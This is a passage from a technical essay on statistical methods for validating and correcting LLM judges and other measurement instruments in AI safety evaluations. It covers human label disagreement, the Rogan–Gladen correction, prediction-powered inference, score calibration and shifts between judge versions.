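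Han and Kim had the same difficulty. Three judges from different providers all disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of comparisons, against 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each comparison had only one human vote, so some of the excess could come from unusual votes that any sensible judge would disagree with, rather than from errors the judges share.

They also show that agreement between judges reveals little without labels. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 pairings and were both wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other caught no mistakes. Checking Haiku against Luna left only eight conclusions, seven of which were right. A team that saw only the judges' agreement couldn't tell these two situations apart. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that judges' scores alone can't settle some questions about the systems,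 even when people agree on the rating scale and the scores are averaged over more judges.

### Human labels are measurements too

The rater, the instructions and the scale can each affect a human label. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages. All three used the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

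The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in ratings comes from the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Raters agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where a safety team most needs reliable labels.

More careful rating probably wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. On some aspects, one psychiatrist consistently gave higher ratings than another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. An average of their ratings may describe a standard that none of them holds. The study had only three raters, so we can't infer from it how common such disagreement is among experts.

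Labels can be useful even when annotators disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a safety classifier had got wrong, and found a kappa of only 0.55 between annotators. Replacing the original labels with the new ones still raised the average F1 score of classifiers trained on the dataset from 0.800 to 0.811. But if two careful people agree only moderately, a judge's low agreement with one of them may be due as much to the task as to the judge.

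Ambiguous rubrics cause a different problem, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Suppose a rubric asks whether a comment is toxic, and the comment is a crude joke between friends. A rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but has to pick one. If people tend to pick "no" when torn and the LLM judge tends to pick "yes", they will often disagree on such comments, even though both consider either answer reasonable. Another judge might match people's forced choices but differ from them on which comments are ambiguous.

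The researchers propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, and comparing judges with people on that basis. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using their method.

"Correct" therefore needs a definition before anyone can calculate accuracy. A label of "harmful" might count as correct if a named expert finds that the answer breaks a written policy, or if at least half of a specified group would call the answer harmful. For some items, it may be best to accept either of two labels. The same judge can have different accuracies under these definitions, so a validation result should state which one it uses.

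### Four tests for any instrument

An instrument's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside tests that don't rely on that agreement alone. The four tests below apply to judges, image detectors, probes and verbalisers.

An instrument should beat a baseline that can't detect the construct. In the table at the start of this section, a program that always prints "harmless" agrees with people on 95% of the answers, while the judge agrees with them on 90%. The rule that counted marks instead of reading explanations was a less obvious baseline of this kind.

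An instrument's signal should disappear when the content it is meant to measure is removed. For example, if a model is used to flag harmful chatbot answers, a team could delete the answers and send this judge only the users' requests. If the judge still flags most of the items it flagged before, it is probably grading how dangerous the requests sound.

The instrument should also distinguish between cases where the right answer is already known. To test a lie detector, researchers can train one model to hide a particular goal and another to admit it, then ask both about the goal. The cases have to be alike in other respects. Otherwise the detector could identify the lies from some other difference, as the persona prompts made possible in the tests of probes.

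Finally, irrelevant changes, such as to the colour of a marker or the wording of a prompt, shouldn't affect the result. When Choi and colleagues added typos, line breaks and synonyms to a prompt about the fluency of summaries, their measure of inconsistency was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, so only GPT-4o met the pass mark of 0.10.

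## Correcting an instrument's errors with human labels

A judge can pass all of these tests and still make mistakes, which distort the measured rate. If people label some of the answers, a team can estimate how often the judge errs and correct the rate. The correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. Any errors in the human labels also affect the corrected rate, because the method assumes the labels are correct.

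### From the raw rate to the true rate

The correction starts from the opening section's formula for the rate a judge reports, which has four quantities:

- θ, the true share of harmful answers
- q₁, the judge's sensitivity
- q₀, the judge's specificity
- p, the raw rate, meaning the share of answers the judge flags on average

The raw rate is the harm that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

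p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so that J is 0.6. Its raw rate depends on the true rate as follows:

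| True harm rate | Raw rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

A raw rate of 30% therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0%, and a raw rate of 42% to a true rate of (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language-model judges and note that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge reports too much harm when the true rate is below 75% and too little when it is above. In most safety evaluations harm is fairly rare, so false alarms outnumber misses and the raw rate is too high.

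The correction works only while the error rates are up to date. Suppose an update to the judge raises its specificity to 0.8, and the true harm rate stays at 20%. The raw rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. A team that still uses the old specificity gets (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 6.7%, and may conclude that its chatbot has become three times safer. With the new specificity, the estimate is 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%, as it should be. The better judge made the outdated correction worse, and the correction also enlarged the false improvement, from 8 points in the raw rate to 13. (The next section covers why error rates change.)

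The method extends to judges with more than two labels, such as refusal, evasion and compliance. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, the team estimates a matrix of how often the judge gives each label to each true class, and inverts it rather than dividing by J. This requires enough human labels in every class, including the rare ones.

### How precise the corrected rate is

A team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of human labels, and this makes the corrected rate less certain. If the judge has graded n answers, and people have separately labelled m₀ harmless answers and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

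[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

The first term in the brackets comes from chance in which answers the judge graded, the second from uncertainty about specificity, and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also make slight adjustments for small samples, but the figures below omit these adjustments unless stated otherwise.

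Suppose the example judge grades 1,000 answers and flags 42% of them, and people label another 200 answers chosen at random, of which 160 are harmless and 40 harmful. Dividing the variance by J² divides the margin by J, which is 0.6, and so widens it from 6.7 points to 11.2. The corrected estimate is therefore 20%, with an interval from about 9% to 31%. The raw rate has a margin of only 3.1 points, but its interval, 39% to 45%, is far above the true rate.

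The width grows as 1/J because the raw rate changes little with the true rate when the judge is weak. With a J of 0.6, a one-point rise in the true harm rate raises the raw rate by 0.6 points, so the correction has to multiply every change in the raw rate, including random error, by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With a J of 0.1, it would multiply them by ten. With a J of 0, the judge flags the same share of answers whatever the true rate is, so no correction is possible.

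Grading more answers with the judge hardly helps. In the example, even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 11.2 points to 10.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

Lee and colleagues checked their interval in simulations with these error rates, 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the average error for all six chatbots tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

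They also estimate that a team needs about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 0.1, given a judge with these error rates, a raw rate of 30% and an unlimited number of judged answers. Their own formula seems to require more. With 100 labels of each kind, it gives an interval from 0 to 0.13, and getting below 0.1 takes about 180 of each. Even 180 is enough only because the true rate in this example is zero and a harm rate can't be negative, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

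### Which answers to label

The two kinds of human label are not equally useful. When harm is rare, most of the answers are harmless, so an error in the specificity matters more than an error in the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmless and harmful answers:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

In the example, the ratio is 1.38 × 1.73, or about 2.4, so 141 of the 200 labels should go to harmless answers and 59 to harmful ones. The margin is then 11.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an even split.

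However, the random sample in the example had a slightly narrower margin, at 11.2 points. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose raw rate is close to the true one, but this judge's raw rate is twice the true rate. Using the corrected 20% in the rule instead of the raw 42% gives 175 harmless answers and 25 harmful ones, with a margin of 11.1 points, which is about as narrow as 200 labels can make it for this judge.

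Nobody knows an answer's true label before reading it, so the team has to start with a pilot. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates, then collecting more of whichever kind the rule calls for. The team shouldn't use the judge's own verdicts to choose the answers unless it adjusts for this, because labelling mostly flagged answers makes the sensitivity look too high and the specificity too low.

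### When human labels alone are better

The team in the example could also ignore the judge and report the share of its 200 random answers that people called harmful. The margin would be 5.5 points, half that of the corrected estimate. With this judge, the human labels alone are more precise at any harm rate.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected estimate from a judge is more precise than one from having people label a random sample of the answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, and the true harm rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. The rate has to be between about 17% and 83% if both are 90%, and between about 6% and 94% if both are 95%. Many safety evaluations report rates below 6%, and for those it would be better to have people label a random sample.

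On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges tested was good enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

A team that has a random sample of human labels doesn't have to choose between them and the judge. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make up for bad luck in which answers people labelled. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts. For a harm rate, the estimate is

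θ = Y + λ × (F_rest − F_lab)

Y is the share of the labelled answers that people called harmful, F_lab is the share of those same answers that the judge flagged, and F_rest is the share of the unlabelled answers that it flagged. With λ = 0, the formula does not use the judge's flags, and with λ = 1, it is the original PPI.

Suppose people call 22% of the 200 labelled answers harmful. The judge flags 45% of those 200, but only 42% of the other 1,000. The labelled sample therefore probably contains slightly more harm than the rest, and the estimate should be a little below 22%. The judge flags far too many answers, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because its false alarms raise both rates equally on average and cancel out.

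The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. If each label y and each verdict f is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, with m labelled answers and n unlabelled ones, it is

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + m/n) × Var(f))

Cov and Var are the covariance and variance across answers. For the example judge, the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J = 0.096 and the variance is p(1 − p) = 0.244, so λ is about 0.33. The estimate is then 22% − 0.33 × 3% = 21%.

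The table compares the methods on the worked example, where the true harm rate is 20%, 1,000 answers are graded only by the judge, and another 200 randomly chosen answers have human labels.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge, no human labels | 42% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | ±11.2 points |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 20% | ±7.1 points |
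| PPI++ (λ = 0.33) | 20% | ±5.0 points |

The original PPI gives this judge too much weight and does worse than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced λ to solve this problem. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that PPI stays valid even when the predictions are poor, and that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

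The gain can still be small. In the example, PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 250, and this gain may not justify the extra work. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, the same 200 labels would be as informative as about 510. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that the improvement from PPI++ is often negligible in practice. It attributes this partly to giving every prediction the same weight, although a model predicts some kinds of items much better than others.

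### Reusing labels for another model

Rogan–Gladen needs human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If those rates are the same for every model, a team can pay for the labels once and use them for years. PPI++ needs a random sample of labelled answers from each model the team evaluates.

Suppose the 200 labelled answers come from an older chatbot, and half of them are harmful. The judge flags 60% of these 200 answers and 42% of the new chatbot's answers. PPI with λ = 1 gives 50% + 42% − 60% = 32%, well above the true 20%, because the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the new chatbot's answers. Rogan–Gladen still gives 20%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where only the share of positive items differed between the labelled set and the test set.

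*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proves that PPI++ can't avoid this trade-off. If a team borrows another model's labels, the only λ that gives the right answer on average is 1/J. In the example, λ is 1/0.6, and the estimate becomes 50% + (42% − 60%) / 0.6 = 20%. With that weight, the PPI++ formula is algebraically identical to Rogan–Gladen, so a small J magnifies its errors in the same way.

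This correction depends on the judge's error rates carrying over to new chatbots. There is good reason to doubt that they do, since the HarmBench classifier missed far more harmful answers in story form than in their original wording. The same judge can therefore have a different sensitivity on a new chatbot that writes differently. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. This helps only if the team has identified the feature that changes the error rates.

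### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler tested what happens when error rates don't carry over, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The models under test were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. A positive here is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

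The calibration labels came from a random third of the questions. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as a team might if it had labels for its current model but none for a new one. On the biology questions in the test set, Gemma answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

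| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
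| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | +0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction put it further ahead, with intervals that exclude the true difference. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma lost credit for about a quarter of its correct answers. The shared correction applies the same error rates to both models, so it divides the raw difference by J, which can make the difference larger but can't change its sign. Mistral's J on Qwen was 0.382, so the correction turned a raw difference of −0.127 into about −0.33.

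Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. On Gemma's answers, Mistral's J was only 0.094, so the correction magnified random errors more than tenfold.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size almost threefold, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. The likely reason is an unlucky random split. With a judge this weak, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts very little weight (about 0.05 for Mistral on Gemma's answers) and relies almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions. If Gemma did unusually well on that third and Qwen unusually badly, the estimate would be too high whichever judge the team used. The two judges did lead to nearly the same overestimate, so more verdicts from them would have done little to correct it.

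### J and its difference between models

Fiedler recommends checking two diagnostics before trusting a corrected estimate. One is J, which shows how much the correction magnifies errors. The other is ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on one model and its J on the other, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the same error rates shouldn't be used to correct both models' estimates. On biology, ΔJ was −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) with Mistral Large as the judge and −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) with Gemma 4 31B. Both intervals exclude zero, so each judge needed separate error rates for the two models.

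The diagnostics detect bad comparisons better than they confirm good ones. On the mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were almost tied, with a true difference of +0.003, but the shared correction estimated the difference as −0.089 and −0.057, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated it as −0.009 and −0.008, with intervals that included the true difference.

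Fiedler's formula for the error from borrowed error rates explains why this can happen. Let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus the borrowed values, and let J be the borrowed one. With many labels, the error in the estimate is

[θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J

The formula also covers an update to the judge. In the worked example, the specificity rose by 0.1 and the sensitivity didn't change, so the error is −0.8 × 0.1 / 0.6, or −13.3 points. This is exactly the gap between the true rate of 20% and the 6.7% given by the outdated correction.

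The corrected rate can be wrong even when ΔJ is zero. Suppose that on a new chatbot the example judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and its specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.8. J is still 0.6, but at a true harm rate of 20% the raw rate is 32%, and correcting it with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 3.3%. A team should therefore compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately across models, as well as J. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes all three, with confidence intervals.

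Computing ΔJ requires human labels for both models, which sharing labels was meant to avoid. Fiedler accepts that this loses part of the saving in labels, and suggests that a team can share labels in later evaluations once it has shown that the error rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models. When each model can have its own labels and J is reasonably high, Fiedler prefers PPI++. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better-looking number.

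A raw difference can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as judge, put Gemma's accuracy at 72.3% when it was 33.4%, and overrated Qwen by almost as much. These errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference between the two models was +0.025, close to the true +0.026, and the comparison alone would not have revealed how inaccurate the judge was.

### Calibrating scores instead of verdicts

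Many judges and probes give a score, and turning it into a yes or no throws away information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep the score and learn what human rating it corresponds to. Their method uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may rise or stay flat but never falls:

1. Sort the labelled answers by the judge's score.
2. Wherever a group with a higher score has a lower average human rating than the group before it, merge the two and give both their joint average.
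3. Repeat until the averages never fall as the score rises.

Suppose the judge gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to four equal groups of answers, and the average human ratings are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. The human ratings of the two middle groups fall as the judge's score rises, so both groups get their average, 0.25. An answer the judge scores at 0.8 counts as 0.70. Across the labelled answers, the corrected scores average 0.325, the same as the human ratings.

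The program converts every answer's score with this curve and averages the results. It then adds the average difference between the human ratings and the converted scores on the labelled answers. Each labelled answer's score is converted with a curve fitted without that answer. As in PPI, adding this difference removes errors the curve would otherwise leave in the average. The curve can also account for the answer's length, so a judge's preference for longer answers doesn't raise the estimate.

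Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions of a chatbot. For the four ordinary versions, 95% intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. However, the "true" ratings came from GPT-5 and the scores from GPT-4.1 nano, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive one, but is weaker evidence of how well either would predict human ratings.

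They also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers, where the judge's average J was 0.41. Both methods had reliable intervals, but their margins were 1.5 points for the calibrated scores and about 13.6 points for Rogan–Gladen.

The advantage of calibrated scores disappears when the labelled answers have a different mix of positives and negatives from the rest. In a test where the true share of positives was about 51%, calibrating on a set with 30% positives gave an estimate 14 points too low, and calibrating on a set with 70% positives gave one 14 points too high. Rogan–Gladen stayed within one point on average. Safety teams often add extra harmful answers to their labelled sets because such answers are rare. Unless they correct for this, a score calibrated on such a set will overstate the share of harmful answers in ordinary traffic.

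### When to report no rate

For each new model, Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 labels and averaging the difference between the labels and the calibrated scores. If the average differs significantly from zero, the team should either recalibrate with labels from that model or not report an absolute level for it.

In their experiment, three versions of the chatbot passed. The fourth, which they had told to be unhelpful, failed. The calibrated judge overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still came last after they corrected for this, so they accept the ranking but not the fourth version's score. In another case, bias could just as easily change the ranking. In a separate test on programming tasks, with unit tests as the ground truth, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

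A small sample can easily miss an error that matters. With 100 labels and the judge from the worked example, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 7 points, which is larger than many of the harm rates that safety teams report. The test also covers only the average difference, so a judge that is too harsh on one topic and too lenient on another can pass.

Another rule covers scores outside the range of the labelled answers. Suppose the labelled answers score between 0.1 and 0.7, and the new model's answers often score above 0.7. With no labels above 0.7, isotonic regression gives all of those answers the same value as an answer at 0.7. If more than 5% of the scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends, the method marks the result "REFUSE-LEVEL". The team then reports only rankings and bounds on the possible values until people have labelled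 answers in the unlabelled range.

If ratings run from 0 to 1, each answer outside the range can be wrong by at most 1, so the 5% limit keeps such answers from shifting the average by more than 5 percentage points. That shift is still far too large when the harm rate is 2%, and Landesberg and Narayan advise stricter limits for high-stakes decisions.

The condition about flat ends is harder to justify. The converted scores stop changing at the edge of the labelled range whether or not the curve was still rising there, and a rising curve gives more reason to think the true values beyond the edge are higher. A cautious team could drop this condition and refuse whenever too many scores fall outside the range.

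## What changes when the model behind the instrument is replaced

A team that has validated its judge and corrected its errors knows how one model behaves on one kind of item. That knowledge can go out of date if the team or its vendor replaces the judge's model, or if a developer replaces the chatbot that the judge measures and the new chatbot's answers no longer resemble those in the validation set. If the judge is an open model, the team can keep it fixed by storing a copy of its weights, but the chatbot can still change.

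Replacing a judge model produces no error message, and neither does giving an old judge unfamiliar answers, because the software checks only the form of the output. In both cases, the judge takes the same prompt and returns a number in the expected range. A probe multiplies its weights by any vector it receives and produces an error only if the vector has the wrong length. Replacing CLIP with OpenCLIP would also weaken the red-circle method without producing an error.

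Even when a new judge scores the same answers, a change in the score is hard to interpret. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases or fail on different items, or the code may parse its replies differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls this evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with a simple model:

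s = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessment of an item on each criterion, w gives the weight of each criterion, and b is an offset that raises or lowers every item's total equally. The function g turns the total into a score on the judge's scale, and a higher total never gives a lower score. The user sees only the score, s.

Suppose a judge rates harmfulness from 0 to 10 by adding two scores, one for how detailed an answer is and one for how serious the harm would be. The table shows five invented answers with their total scores from the old judge and after three different changes. A total of 5 or more counts as harmful.

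| Answer | Detail, seriousness | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Stopped discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1, 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 5, 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| E | 5, 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Counted as harmful | | 60% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

When replacing the model shifts the scale's origin, the additive constant b changes. In this example b falls by 2, so every score falls by 2 and the reported harm rate drops from 60% to 40%. The order of the answers stays the same, and adding 2 to each new score restores the original scores.

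Changing w can change the order. In the example, the weights go from 1 and 1 to 1.5 for detail and 0.5 for seriousness, and B overtakes C. The average and the harm rate stay the same, but the judge now flags B instead of C. No recalibration can fix this, because it would have to turn C's higher old score into a new score lower than B's. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the items are varied enough, an increasing function can convert all the old scores into the new ones only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old.

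A judge stops discriminating between answers when g becomes almost flat. In the last column, totals from 2 to 10 become scores from 5.8 to 6.2, which all round to 6. The average is still 6, so a team that tracked only the average would miss this change, as it would miss the change of order. Recalibration can't recover the differences between answers, because they all have the same score.

### Three upgrades tested on research proposals

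Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had the old and new versions of three open models score the same 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Each proposal came with ratings and verified flaws from human reviewers. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, settings and analysis code for each stage before any judge produced output for that stage, and logged 17 later amendments.

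Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, a fixed set for comparing the two versions. Twelve anchors were chosen because they were sound, twelve because they were flawed, and 24 for neither reason. The remaining 300 proposals formed the pool.

In the table, shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and a positive shift means the new version is stricter. Separation is the distance between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, also in SD. The rank correlations are Kendall's tau, computed on the pool.

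| Upgrade | Average shift | Separation, old to new | Correlation of old with new | Same version run twice, old / new | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 59% |

Qwen's scoring became more lenient by about 0.3 SD, or roughly half a point. The shift was nearly the same on the anchors and the pool, so it was mostly a constant offset. The ranking of the proposals changed only slightly more than it did when the same version scored them twice.

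Gemma's average on the pool hardly changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, and the interval for the shift includes zero. However, this is because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 SD on the middle third and 0.43 SD on the top third.

Zhang and Yang take this reversal as a sign that the ranking of proposals changed, but a judge that used more of its scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The rank correlations are better evidence. The two versions correlated with each other at 0.51, while each correlated with itself at 0.70 or more.

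Gemma 4 is also the better judge. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges in the study. Upgrading the model can therefore improve an instrument while making its new scores incomparable with the old ones.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores no longer discriminated between most proposals. Nothing else about its output looked wrong. All of its replies parsed, and its written reasons were specific to each proposal. The fault was in turning assessments into scores, because when the model was asked only to list flaws, its lists distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did.

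The 59% turnover for Mistral is much weaker evidence of a broken instrument than the 93%. Choosing the new top 30% at random would have replaced 70% of the group, and when most scores tie, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the group. Mistral-Small 3.1 was also noisy, and 38% of its top group changed on a second run. A later analysis in the same paper implies a turnover of only about 34% for this upgrade, which is 14 percentage points more than the average for repeat runs.

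The collapse depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made no difference, but paraphrasing the rubric reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a deliberate bug, the same Mistral model was much more lenient than its predecessor but still told good code from bad. Qwen, which had shifted clearly on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A team that uses one judge for several tasks therefore has to check an upgrade on each task.

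### Attempts to close the gap

Zhang and Yang tested whether the two versions' scores differ only because the newer version knows more about the proposals, for example because the published papers were in its training data. They had a separate model extract facts from each proposal and gave them to both versions of Qwen and Gemma. If knowledge explained the gap, this should have brought the scores together, but the gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

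Irrelevant facts from the same research area narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so the small effect probably came from the format of the added text. The experiment is evidence against using background facts as a remedy, but it doesn't test the effect of expert evidence, because the real facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Short lists of actual flaws narrowed Qwen's gap, but a preregistered repeat on Mistral showed no such effect.

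Linear recalibration also failed. The researchers fitted the formula

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. For Qwen, it left a gap 15% larger than before. For Gemma, it turned a gap of 0.055 SD into one of 0.74 SD. Gemma 3 had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to estimate γ.

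Fitting the formula to 80 random proposals from the pool met the requirement in 77% of attempts for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma. Even a formula fitted to the whole pool left most of the differences on individual proposals in place, reducing their standard deviation from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

For Qwen, much of that remaining variation was probably noise, which no formula could remove. Two measurements of each proposal's gap correlated at only 0.25. For Gemma they correlated at 0.81, so the versions consistently disagreed about particular proposals.

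### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls. Both versions score the anchors, and the team asks three questions in this order:

1. Has the new judge stopped discriminating? It has if one score covers more than half of the items, or if the separation between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30. The team should then not deploy it.
2. Has the order changed? It has if the two versions correlate with each other less than either correlates with itself on a repeat run. The team should then rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
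3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of anchors, the team should calibrate the scores.

The order of the checks matters because a judge that gives almost every item the same score can also fail the later checks, and calibrating it would achieve nothing. The share of items with the same score is the more reliable of the two signs of collapse. The other sign, separation below 0.30, appeared for Mistral in only 51% of resamples of the anchors.

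The test was then applied to two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 scored more strictly than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD and still separated sound anchors from flawed ones well. The two versions disagreed on whether an anchor met the pass mark in 12.5% of cases, which meant that calibration was needed under the test. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and the disagreement was 33%, which calibration reduced to 19%. Calibration couldn't change which proposals ranked highest, because it keeps the scores in their original order.

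DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42 SD, and the test again indicated that calibration was needed. Nobody checked this result on the pool. Across the five pairs, newer or larger judges were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient.

These trials didn't test the question about order, because the rule that Zhang and Yang froze in advance used only the separation and the disagreement about the pass mark. On the anchors, the two GPT versions correlated less with each other (0.85) than with themselves (0.89 and 0.92), so applying the question about order literally would have meant rescoring instead of calibrating. The same would have been true for all three open models, including Qwen. Because the question allows no margin for chance, applying it would probably mean rescoring after most upgrades.

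Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after part of the data existed, so only the commercial pairs test them independently. The anchors also gave estimates of the shift that were too large for Gemma and too small for GPT.

The data are research proposals rather than harmful answers, and the test's limit on the share of items with the most common score wouldn't work for many safety judges. If 10% of answers are harmful, a perfect yes-or-no judge gives the other 90% the same label, so the test would reject the judge. A safety team would need either a balanced set of anchors or a different measure, such as Youden's J.

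### Larger and newer judges

A team might accept a break in its scores if the new judge were reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, tested this on Qwen3 at four sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and on four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. It compared neighbouring models in each series on three sets of human-labelled answer pairs, which gave 18 comparisons.

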